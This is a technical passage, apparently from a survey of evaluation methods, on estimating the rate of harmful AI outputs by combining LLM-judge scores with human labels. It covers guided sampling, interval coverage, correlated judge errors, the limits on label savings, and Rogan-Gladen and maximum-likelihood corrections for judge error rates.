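| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | – |

The estimate is the harmful share of the flagged labels times 5.85%, plus the harmful share of the unflagged labels times 94.15%. Its standard error is 0.23 points, and matching that would take about 1,850 random labels.

With this judge, the best allocation gives 41% of the labels to flagged outputs whatever the harm rate θ. For each group, the rule multiplies its share of the outputs by the standard deviation of its labels. The result is √(0.90 × 0.05) × √(θ(1 − θ)) for flagged outputs and √(0.10 × 0.95) × √(θ(1 − θ)) for unflagged ones. Both contain √(θ(1 − θ)), so the ratio between them does not depend on θ. The standard error is also always 52% of what random labels alone would give. An evaluator can therefore plan the split from the judge's sensitivity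 and specificity, without first guessing the harm rate.

Kim also works out how to divide labels between two groups, but finds much smaller savings. Unequal labelling cuts the number of human ratings by at most 12.9% when R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and by little more than 2% when R² is 0.6 and 0.3. Kim's calculation assumes that human ratings have the same variance in both groups, which isn't true when harms are rare. Here the variance of the labels is more than 120 times as high among flagged outputs as among the rest, and nearly all the gain comes from that difference.

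Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its number of views and its risk score. In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. A language model labels the sample and people check part of it. The system therefore measures how often users see content the model would label a violation, unless Pinterest corrects for the model's errors.

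Dobi and colleagues also simulated less accurate risk scores. A severely degraded score made the intervals 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on a good score also widened the intervals. Raising the score to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as leaving it unchanged, because a few items then carried very large weights.

### Why unflagged outputs must keep a chance of selection

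Unflagged outputs receive 59% of the labels, even though only one in a thousand of them is harmful. If they had no chance of a label, positivity would fail, and the estimate would leave out the harms that the judge missed. It would converge to 0.9% instead of 1.0%. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.60 instead of 0.90, the estimate would converge to 0.6%, and the error would not show in the labels.

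Graded scores can lead to the same problem less visibly. If a judge gives an output a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the rule based on expected error will almost never select it for labelling. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues impose a minimum labelling probability, and Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score. Evaluators can also mix guided and uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) chooses the mixture by estimating how good the uncertainty scores are, because poor scores can make estimates from guided labelling very noisy.

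A floor doesn't ensure that the rest of the labels are allocated well. The best rule depends on how much the *human* labels vary, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance, and a judge's confidence is an unreliable substitute. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested allocation rules on 19 question-answering systems, where the human label recorded whether the cited evidence supported an answer. They sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten groups by automatic score and compared two ways of dividing 250 labels among the groups. One allocated labels in proportion to group size, and the other also used the variation that the scores implied.

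The second method lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost exactly 1, which implied that the answers hardly varied, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five. But people had found only 77% of the group's answers supported. When Liu and colleagues made the scores artificially more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations.

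Disagreement between judges can be an even worse guide to which items people should label. Judges can disagree about an output that every person would call safe, or give the same answer on one that people disagree about. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, choosing the items the judges disagreed on most required markedly more labels than choosing items uniformly at random. Choosing by the judges' average uncertainty did about as well as choosing uniformly, and a rule that learned from earlier labels where human answers varied needed 10.4% fewer labels.

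Liu and colleagues recommend starting with labels allocated in proportion to group size and a weighted average of the human labels, which uses much of the information in the scores. Across eight tests on human preferences, skipping the grouping increased the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. With ten groups, even the best linear correction using the scores reduced the error by only 1% to 5.3% across all their main tests. The case for departing from proportional allocation is stronger for rare harms, because flagged and unflagged outputs differ so much in how variable they are, but the evaluator should still check it with a pilot.

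### Intervals built on a handful of harmful labels

Random selection makes the estimate right on average, but it doesn't make the usual 95% interval reliable. That interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed and that its variability can be estimated well from the sample. Both assumptions can fail when few of the labeled items are harmful. At a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 items includes five harmful ones on average. About one sample in eight has two or fewer, and the interval then lies entirely below the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

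Guided labelling finds more harm, with about 31 harmful outputs among the 204 flagged outputs it labels. But the 296 unflagged outputs it labels include only 0.3 harmful ones on average, and in 73% of samples they include none. In those samples, the usual formula adds no uncertainty for unflagged outputs, as if all of them were certain to be harmless. When a sample contains one harmful unflagged output, that label raises the estimate by 0.32 percentage points, almost a third of the true rate.

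With the judge in the example, coverage is still about 90%. Suppose the evaluator divides the labels in the same way but the judge's true sensitivity is 0.60. The standard error would be 0.38 points, still lower than the 0.45 from random labels. But 28% of samples would contain none of the harms the judge missed. These samples would give narrow intervals that are nearly always too low, and the evaluator would have no reason to doubt them. As a result, coverage would drop to about 75%.

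Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this problem in real data. They estimated the rate of fraud among 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, using labels for 2.5% of them. Uniform sampling gave 92.1% coverage, both with and without a model's predictions. The three methods that used the model to guide the labelling had coverage of 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0%.

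Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is rare fraud combined with confident mistakes by the model, which had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. If a sample contains none of these 39, it underestimates both the fraud rate and the uncertainty of the estimate. Half of the sampling was uniform, which guaranteed each transaction at least a 1.25% chance of being labelled. If those 39 frauds had had only that chance, about 61% of samples would have missed all of them. Coverage was close to 95% on the seven other datasets, where positive cases were more common, though guided labelling was less precise than uniform sampling on two of them.

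Adapting the allocation to early labels can also make confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot to allocate the remaining labels and then pooled all the labels, the usual 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Some confidence intervals are valid at any sample size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how harm is distributed. With the 204 and 296 labels here, that interval would be about ±7.5 percentage points, far too wide for a harm rate of 1%.

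It is more useful to treat the two groups separately and use an exact binomial bound for the unflagged one. If none of the 296 labeled outputs in that group is harmful, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.0% of unflagged outputs are. Unflagged outputs are 94% of the total, so they could contribute as much as 0.95 percentage points to the overall harm rate, on top of the 0.9 points from flagged outputs. The standard error of 0.23 describes how the estimate would vary over many repetitions of the study, but an evaluator who finds no harmful unflagged outputs in a single study cannot rule out a harm rate nearly twice the estimate. Lowering the possible contribution from unflagged outputs to 0.2 points would take about 1,400 unflagged labels, all of them safe.

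## How much does each additional judge add?

When the human labels are drawn at random, an additional judge improves the estimate to the extent that it raises R², the share of the variance in human labels that the judges' scores explain. The size of the increase depends heavily on whether the new judge makes the same mistakes as the others.

### One coefficient for each judge

PPI++ multiplies one judge's scores by a coefficient λ. With K judges, the evaluator can give each its own coefficient:

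θ̂ = (average label) + Σ λₖ × (average Jₖ of unlabelled outputs − average Jₖ of labelled outputs)

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this vector PPI++ and credits it to Miao and colleagues (2024). As with a single λ, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficients.

When unlabelled outputs far outnumber labelled ones, the best coefficients come from a linear regression of the human labels on all the judges' scores. The variance is then about (1 − R²) Var(Y)/n, where R² is from that regression. The empirical likelihood method of Gao and colleagues has the same large-sample variance if it uses every judge's raw score and outputs are labelled at a constant rate.

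### Judges that resemble one another

Suppose each of K judges has correlation r with the human label, and every pair of judges has correlation c. The judges are interchangeable, so the best coefficients are equal and only the average score matters. If each score has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 + (K − 1)c)/K, while its covariance with the standardised label is still r. Squaring the correlation gives

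R² = K r² / (1 + (K − 1)c)

As K grows, R² approaches r²/c. The table assumes r = 0.6 and a very large number of scored outputs. It shows roughly how many human labels, combined with the judges' scores, would match the precision of 500 random labels alone.

| Judges | R² if c = 0.60 | Labels needed | R² if c = 0.36 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 320 | 0.36 | 320 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 255 | 0.63 | 186 |
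| 9 | 0.56 | 221 | 0.84 | 82 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The value 0.36 is r², the correlation two judges would have if they agreed only because both track the human label. Their errors would then cancel out as more judges were added. When the correlation between judges, c, is 0.60, they also share errors that averaging cannot remove. At that correlation, a second judge saves 45 labels, but a ninth saves only two or three.

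Judges that differ from one another can add much more. Suppose judge A has correlation 0.6 with the human label, and judge B is uncorrelated with the label but has correlation 0.6 with A. For example, B might measure how alarming the topic is, which influences A's verdicts but is unrelated to harm in this population. B alone doesn't help predict the label, but the two together have an R² of 0.36/(1 − 0.36) = 0.56, about as much as nine similar judges. The regression gives B a negative coefficient, which subtracts the topic's influence on A's verdicts. A majority vote cannot do this, because it counts every flag as evidence of harm.

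### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 language-inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had 100 human answers, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the most common one. Kohli computed the correlation φ between the errors of every pair of judges and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

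effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas Kohli's model of independent judges predicted fewer than one.

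Results were similar on other material. Two further sets of inference questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test in which judges chose the better of two answers gave 1.99. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. Some of the overlap comes from ambiguous questions, on which people disagree too: ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67.

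Using judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

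Majority voting was therefore barely more accurate than the best single judge. On the main test it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for that judge. If the judges had been independent, with the same error rates, majority voting was predicted to be right 94% of the time. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the figure only to 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between the judges' errors, much as a regression does. These closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on the preference test but did worse than majority voting on one set of inference questions. Such weights can help, but they are hard to estimate.

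Li and colleagues compared 32 judges with human answers to similar questions and found no more independence in the larger panel. By Kohli's measure, their judges provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three sets. Of these tests, the closest to measuring a harm rate was their run of 32 judges, some of them different, on 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. This panel provided only 1.68 effective votes, and its combined votes matched the distribution of human ratings about as well as 1.5 randomly drawn human ratings would.

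An error correlation φ is not the same as the correlation c between scores, but a simple case connects them. If half of all outputs are harmful and every judge is right 80% of the time on harmful and safe outputs alike, then r is 0.6 and

c = r² + (1 − r²)φ

With φ = 0.391, c is 0.61, almost the same as in the table's less favourable case. The toxicity result implies an average φ of about 0.58, which would make c about 0.73. R² could then not exceed 0.49 with any number of judges, compared with 0.36 for one judge.

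For rare harms, the most important question is whether judges raise the same false alarms. Take the earlier judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of safe ones, in a population where 1% of outputs are harmful. Suppose the evaluator adds an equally good judge, and the two miss harms independently of each other:

| Judges and method | R² | Labels needed to match 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.13 | 435 |
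| Two, independent false flags, one coefficient each | 0.23 | 385 |
| Two, independent false flags, average label for each pattern | 0.62 | 190 |
| Two, half of false flags shared, average label for each pattern | 0.20 | 401 |

When false flags are independent, 77% of the outputs that both judges flag are harmful, compared with 15% of those that one judge flags when used alone. As in the earlier two-judge example, capturing that jump requires a separate term in the model for "both flagged". When the judges share half of their false flags, only 25% of the outputs that both flag are harmful, and most of the gain disappears. In that case, the judges' errors on safe outputs have a correlation of 0.47, between Kohli's average and the correlation implied by the toxicity test.

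Evaluators can consider how varied the judges' errors are when choosing a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for the best replacements for one or two of them. On all four datasets, the replacements improved the majority vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and raised a measure of how varied the judges' errors were by 25% to 56%. The search replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Because Li and colleagues searched and measured on the same items, the gains on new outputs would probably be smaller.

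### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many human labels a judge could save under any unbiased method. Their setting covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether a response is safe, and a labelled sample drawn uniformly at random. They prove that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many outputs it scores.

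The condition is easy to meet when harms are rare. A model "succeeds" when its output is safe, so its score is 1 − θ, and the limit applies whenever the judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 1%, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with people between 50% and 99% of the time. The judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of safe ones agrees with people about 95% of the time whatever the harm rate, so the limit applies to it at harm rates of 5% and 1% but not at 20%, where its R² is 0.67.

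Dorner and colleagues extend the result to graded scores, and the argument is short. Let p be the probability of harm given the scores. If the evaluator drew a verdict at random, calling the output harmful with probability p, the verdict would be wrong in a share 2E[p(1 − p)] of cases. The part of the variance in the labels that the scores don't explain is

1 − R² = E[p(1 − p)] / (θ(1 − θ))

If the random verdicts are wrong at least as often as outputs are harmful, E[p(1 − p)] is at least θ/2. The unexplained share is then at least 1/(2(1 − θ)), which is never below one half.

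Since p can come from any number of judges, the same limit applies to a panel unless its combined prediction is accurate enough. The limit does not apply to the two judges with independent false flags, because their random verdicts would be wrong for 0.75% of outputs, which is less than the 1% that are harmful. If the judges share half of their false flags, their random verdicts would be wrong for 1.6% of outputs, and the limit applies.

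A more general version of the theorem shows how accurate a judge must be to reduce the need for human labels further. If the judge makes ε errors for every harmful output from the evaluated model, where ε is at most 1, the effective number of labels can grow by a factor of at most 2/ε. A tenfold gain therefore requires no more than one judge error for every five harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge would have to agree with people at least 99.8% of the time.

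Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Graded scores raised it slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

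An evaluator can get past this limit by changing the conditions, though Kohli still described it as a fundamental ceiling in 2026. Dorner and colleagues suggest that a judge may be more accurate than the model if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit also assumes uniform sampling. In the earlier example with a 1% harm rate, using the judge to guide the labelling gave a factor of 3.7. Dorner and colleagues were less optimistic about sampling within groups, because in their tests the judge rarely more than doubled the efficiency of ordinary stratified sampling.

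### Many coefficients, few labels

The R² in these calculations assumes that the evaluator knows the best coefficients. In practice the evaluator estimates them from the labelled sample, and each additional coefficient adds noise. For normally distributed data and a very large number of unlabelled outputs, a standard result gives the variance relative to labels alone as

(1 − R²) × (n − 2)/(n − K − 2)

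The judges therefore help only if R² is greater than K/(n − 2). With one judge, this is the threshold for PPI++ given earlier. For the similar judges with r = c = 0.6, the relative variance is:

| Labels | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges, separate coefficients | Nine judges, averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

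With 20 labels, fitting nine coefficients is worse than using one judge. Averaging the nine scores and fitting one coefficient to the average avoids this problem, but it cannot subtract one judge's errors from another's. Rare harms make fitting harder than the table suggests. At a harm rate of 1%, 500 labels include only about five harmful outputs, too few to estimate nine coefficients reliably.

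Cowen-Breen and colleagues bound the extra error that comes from estimating how the scores vary together. For scores between 0 and 1, this error grows roughly with √(K/n), and the bound is looser when some judges nearly duplicate one another. In their experiments the best remedy was Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated correlations towards zero and evens out the variances.

Using the same labelled sample to fit the coefficients and make the correction also introduces a small bias, which adding only unlabelled outputs does not remove. In one experiment with 250 labels, the coverage of 95% intervals fell about a percentage point short as the judge budget grew. With only ten labels, coverage was well below 95% for every method tested.

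Sometimes one judge needs more than one coefficient. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, point out that a judge may be informative about some outputs and misleading about others, so that its overall correlation with the label is close to zero. PPI++ then ignores it. Their method, filtered PPI, uses the judge's scores only in a region S where they help:

θ̂ = (average label) + λ × (average of J × 1[X in S] over unlabelled outputs − the same average over labelled outputs)

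Here 1[X in S] is 1 for outputs in the region and 0 elsewhere. This indicator applies to both labelled and unlabelled outputs, so the estimate remains unbiased when the region is fixed.

In one example, X follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, the label is X plus noise, and the prediction is (X − 1)² − 1. The prediction rises with the label when X is above 1 and falls as the label rises when X is below 1, so their overall correlation is zero and PPI++ doesn't reduce the variance of the estimate. Using the prediction only where X is above 1 reduces that variance from (1 + σ²)/n to about (0.84 + σ²)/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

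The discarded half is also informative, and giving it a separate, negative coefficient would double the reduction. Filtering needs fewer coefficients, but the evaluator has to use the labels to find the region. Xu and Sun prove that, if few outputs lie close to the region's boundary, their method can find the region and then has a lower large-sample variance than PPI++. When estimating harm rates, an evaluator who already suspects that a judge fails on fiction could specify that group in advance instead of searching for it.

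### Which judges to pay for

Vector PPI++ runs every judge on every output it uses, which is wasteful if one judge is expensive. A cascade uses a cheap judge to estimate the average score of a costly one. Suppose people label n outputs, the costly judge A and the cheap judge B both score another N, and B alone scores a further M. The estimate is

θ̂ = average of (Y − λJ_A) over the n outputs + average of (λJ_A − λ′J_B) over the N outputs + average of λ′J_B over the M outputs

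The judges' scores cancel on average, leaving θ. When M is much larger than N, the average of B's scores is precise, and A's scores are needed only to correct that average.

The method that Cowen-Breen and colleagues propose, MultiPPI, includes both designs as special cases. Let S be any set of raters that could score the same output, such as {human, A, B}, {A, B} or {B}. For each set, the evaluator chooses the number of outputs n_S that this set will score and a list of weights w_S, with one weight for each rater. The estimate adds up the weighted average scores from all the sets. If c_S is the cost per output, B the budget and V_S the covariance matrix of the scores in set S, MultiPPI minimises the variance

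Σ (1/n_S) × w_Sᵀ V_S w_S

subject to three conditions:

- the total cost Σ c_S n_S is at most B;
- the weights on the human label add up to 1 across the sets;
- the weights on each judge add up to 0 across the sets.

The conditions on the weights make the estimate unbiased no matter what errors the judges make. If the evaluator allows fractional sample sizes and rounds them afterwards, standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

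Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that MultiPPI is minimax optimal when the covariance matrix is known. This means that no other estimator within the budget, even a biased or nonlinear one, has a lower worst-case mean squared error across all distributions with that covariance matrix. Other estimators can be better for a particular distribution. In the earlier example with a 1% harm rate, adding a "both flagged" term raised R² from 0.23 to 0.62, but MultiPPI could use that term only if the evaluator supplied it as an additional score.

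They tested MultiPPI with 250 labelled items and judge budgets of up to 2,000 queries to the most expensive judge, repeating each setting 500,000 times:

| Quantity estimated | Judges | What MultiPPI chose |
|---|---|---|
| How often people preferred one chatbot to another | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mainly Flash at low budgets, both together at high ones |
| Share of 500 maths solutions that were correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning | Mainly the 125-word version at low budgets, a cascade at high ones |
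| Share of facts consistent with biographies of 524 computer scientists | Debates among copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | A mixture that changed with the budget |

In all three experiments, MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error at every budget than labels alone, PPI++ with any single judge, and vector PPI++. The best of these alternatives changed with the budget, so an evaluator choosing one in advance could easily have chosen badly. A higher price did not guarantee a better judge. In the chatbot test, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about four times as much as Flash, but its correlation with human preferences was no higher.

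In the maths test, longer reasoning made the judge's scores correlate more strongly with the correct labels but made their average more biased. On balance, this helps an evaluator who has human labels, because the labels correct the bias. The biography test is weaker evidence about human labelling because its reference labels were majority votes from five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of possible sets doubles with each judge. A simpler version uses only each judge alone, all the judges together, and all the judges with the human label. It performed about as well as using every set in these experiments, though Cowen-Breen and colleagues have no proof that it always will.

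*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which the evaluator wants an accurate score for every item and has no human labels. It assumes that each judge's scores vary at random from one query to the next but average to the true score, and that all queries are independent. Under these assumptions, each item needs only one judge, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. For example, ten scores from a judge that costs one cent per query cost the same as one score from a ten-cent judge. Even if the one-cent judge has four times the variance, the average of its ten scores has only 40% of the variance of the ten-cent judge's single score. Because the variances are unknown, the paper's algorithm spends part of the budget estimating them and the rest on the judges that look best.

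The algorithm was more accurate than dividing queries equally, both in a simulation with 1,000 items and ten judges and on real scores from three language models. But on the real scores, the error levelled off above zero as the budget grew. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the consensus scores used as the truth, a difference that repeated queries do not remove.

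## Can judge errors be corrected by measuring or modelling error rates instead?

PPI corrects a judge by its average error on the labelled sample and does not separate misses from false flags. Epidemiologists instead measure how often an imperfect medical test detects the disease and how often it raises a false alarm, then use both rates to estimate the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and some evaluators now apply it to judges.

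### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge flags harmful outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and safe outputs at a rate of 1 − specificity. Its overall flag rate p is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if every output were safe. The denominator, Youden's index, is the judge's flag rate on harmful outputs minus its flag rate on safe ones.

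The judge in the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 5.85% of outputs when 1% are harmful. The formula recovers the true rate, since 0.0085/0.85 is 1.0%. But if the evaluator takes the specificity to be 0.94, the estimate is −0.2%, and at 0.96 it is 2.2%. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by only about 0.01 points, because so few outputs are harmful.

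With 500 random labels, the standard error of the specificity is about one percentage point, so roughly one sample in five would give a negative estimate of the harm rate.

In practice, the correction formula can produce negative rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, p = 0, and the formula cannot give a positive rate for any judge that is better than chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids an impossible number but leaves the evaluator with no useful estimate.

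### How it compares with PPI

The most direct comparison is in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, which covers Rogan–Gladen, PPI, PPI++, the recalibrated estimator and maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood chooses the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels and flags most probable. For yes-or-no judges and a random labelled sample, the paper proves this ordering of large-sample variances:

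recalibrated = maximum likelihood = PPI++ ≤ PPI ≤ Rogan–Gladen

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the share of harmful outputs in a random labelled sample, which is itself an estimate of θ. Maximum likelihood models the same error rates but also uses that share, so modelling error rates does not in itself reduce precision.

The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, that the variance formulas imply for the same judge with 500 random labels and a very large number of scored outputs.

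| Harm rate | Labels alone | Recalibrated judge | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.79 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is clearly better than using the human labels alone when 20% of outputs are harmful, but when 1% are harmful, it is more than twice as noisy as the labels alone.

Weak judges make the gap larger, because the Rogan–Gladen variance is divided by the square of Youden's index. In the paper's simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the recalibrated estimator. Maximum likelihood intervals were slightly wider than those from PPI++ and the recalibrated estimator. When only 1% of outputs had labels, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased.

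The chatbot comparisons gave the same ranking. Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were almost uninformative because they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the best methods.

### When the labels come from somewhere else

The ordering assumes that the labelled sample represents the target outputs. If it doesn't, Rogan–Gladen can be the better choice. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that each method needs a different quantity to carry over from the labelled sample to the target:

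| Method | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|
| PPI | The judge's average error |
| Recalibrated judge | The harmful share of flagged outputs, and of unflagged ones |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

A judge's average error depends on how common harm is, even if its sensitivity and specificity never change. When Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that held the true rate in the target at 50% and varied it in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased.

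Based on Lin and colleagues' counts for the 500 SARSteer responses, their judge has a sensitivity of 183/186 = 0.984 and a specificity of 271/314 = 0.863. Suppose an evaluator reuses those labels for a system with a true harm rate of 5%, and both error rates stay the same. The judge would then flag 17.9% of outputs, compared with 45.2% in the labelled sample.

All three corrections start from the labelled harm rate of 37.2% and adjust it for the difference in flag rates:

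θ̂ = 37.2% + λ × (17.9% − 45.2%)

These estimators differ only in λ. PPI uses 1, which gives 9.9%. The recalibrated judge uses 0.80, the slope in the labelled sample, and gives 15.4%. Rogan–Gladen uses 1 divided by Youden's index, or 1.18, and gives the correct 5.0%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that only this last λ removes the bias when the labels come from another system. It also explains why Rogan–Gladen is unstable. As a judge gets worse, Rogan–Gladen's λ grows without limit, while that of PPI++ shrinks towards zero.

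However, error rates measured on one set of outputs often don't apply to another. The kind of refusal that the SARSteer judge wrongly flagged would be rarer in ordinary traffic, so the specificity might be 0.99 instead of 0.863. The judge would then flag 5.9% of outputs, and the formula, still using 0.863, would give a harm rate of −9%.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias exactly. In large samples it is

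[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / Youden's index

where each change is the target value minus the value in the labelled sample, and Youden's index comes from the labelled sample. They cite an analysis of three judges that graded web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is, even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading.

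A judge's error rates can also depend on its relation to the system it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two models on biology questions, where one judge's Youden's index was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put the better model 33 percentage points behind, when it was 4.8 points ahead.

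The evaluator can try to fix this by measuring error rates separately for each kind of output, but that takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent runs into 48 kinds and required five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels from earlier runs, only 21% of the target runs belonged to kinds with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. A doubly robust estimator that used labels for a random 12% of the target runs had an average error of about two points.

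### Constraining the error rates

Maximum likelihood can produce implausible error rates when labels are few. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit this by allowing only values within set bounds. Their constrained maximum likelihood method works in three steps:

1. From the labelled sample, compute a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-flag rate (1 − specificity). Each is a 75% credible interval, meaning that it has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a prior that treats all values as equally likely.
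2. Write down the probability of all the data. Each labelled output contributes the probability of its human label and flag together, such as θ × sensitivity for a harmful output that the judge flagged. Each unlabelled output contributes only the probability of its flag.
3. Find the harm rate and error rates that maximise this probability, with both error rates kept inside their ranges.

Bounds could also come from outside knowledge of the judge. Shen and colleagues take theirs from labels already in the likelihood, so these bounds add no information. They help by reducing variance, though they introduce a little bias.

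The method improves modestly on PPI++ and the recalibrated estimator. On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe responses from the model Alpaca-7B, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than theirs, roughly the same gain as having a tenth more labels. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest gains when there were the fewest labels.

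Wrong bounds cause a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues derive this bias for the simplest case, where the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. When failures are rare, an error in the false-flag rate matters far more than an error in the sensitivity, as it does for Rogan–Gladen. For the judge in the running example, with a 1% harm rate, 500 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, their formula implies that setting the false-flag rate one percentage point too high lowers the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points. With enough data, the unconstrained method becomes more accurate, because its variance keeps falling while this bias remains.

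Ranges computed from the labels narrow as labels accumulate, which reduces the problem, but a 75% interval will still miss the true value fairly often. The theory does not cover intervals that reuse the labels, so only the experiments support this version.

### Learning error rates from agreement between judges

Latent class models, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 for observers who disagree, are meant to estimate the error rates of several judges without any human labels. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of verdicts.

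One judge provides one number, its flag rate, but there are three unknowns: the harm rate θ and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Two judges provide three numbers for five unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of flags, whose shares provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. The equations can then be solved if the judges err independently among harmful outputs and among safe ones.

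Ameur and colleagues give the formulas. Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the judges' Youden indices, c₁₂ the covariance between the first two judges' flags, and T the average product of all three flags' deviations from their own averages. Then

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)D₁D₂, and likewise for the other pairs

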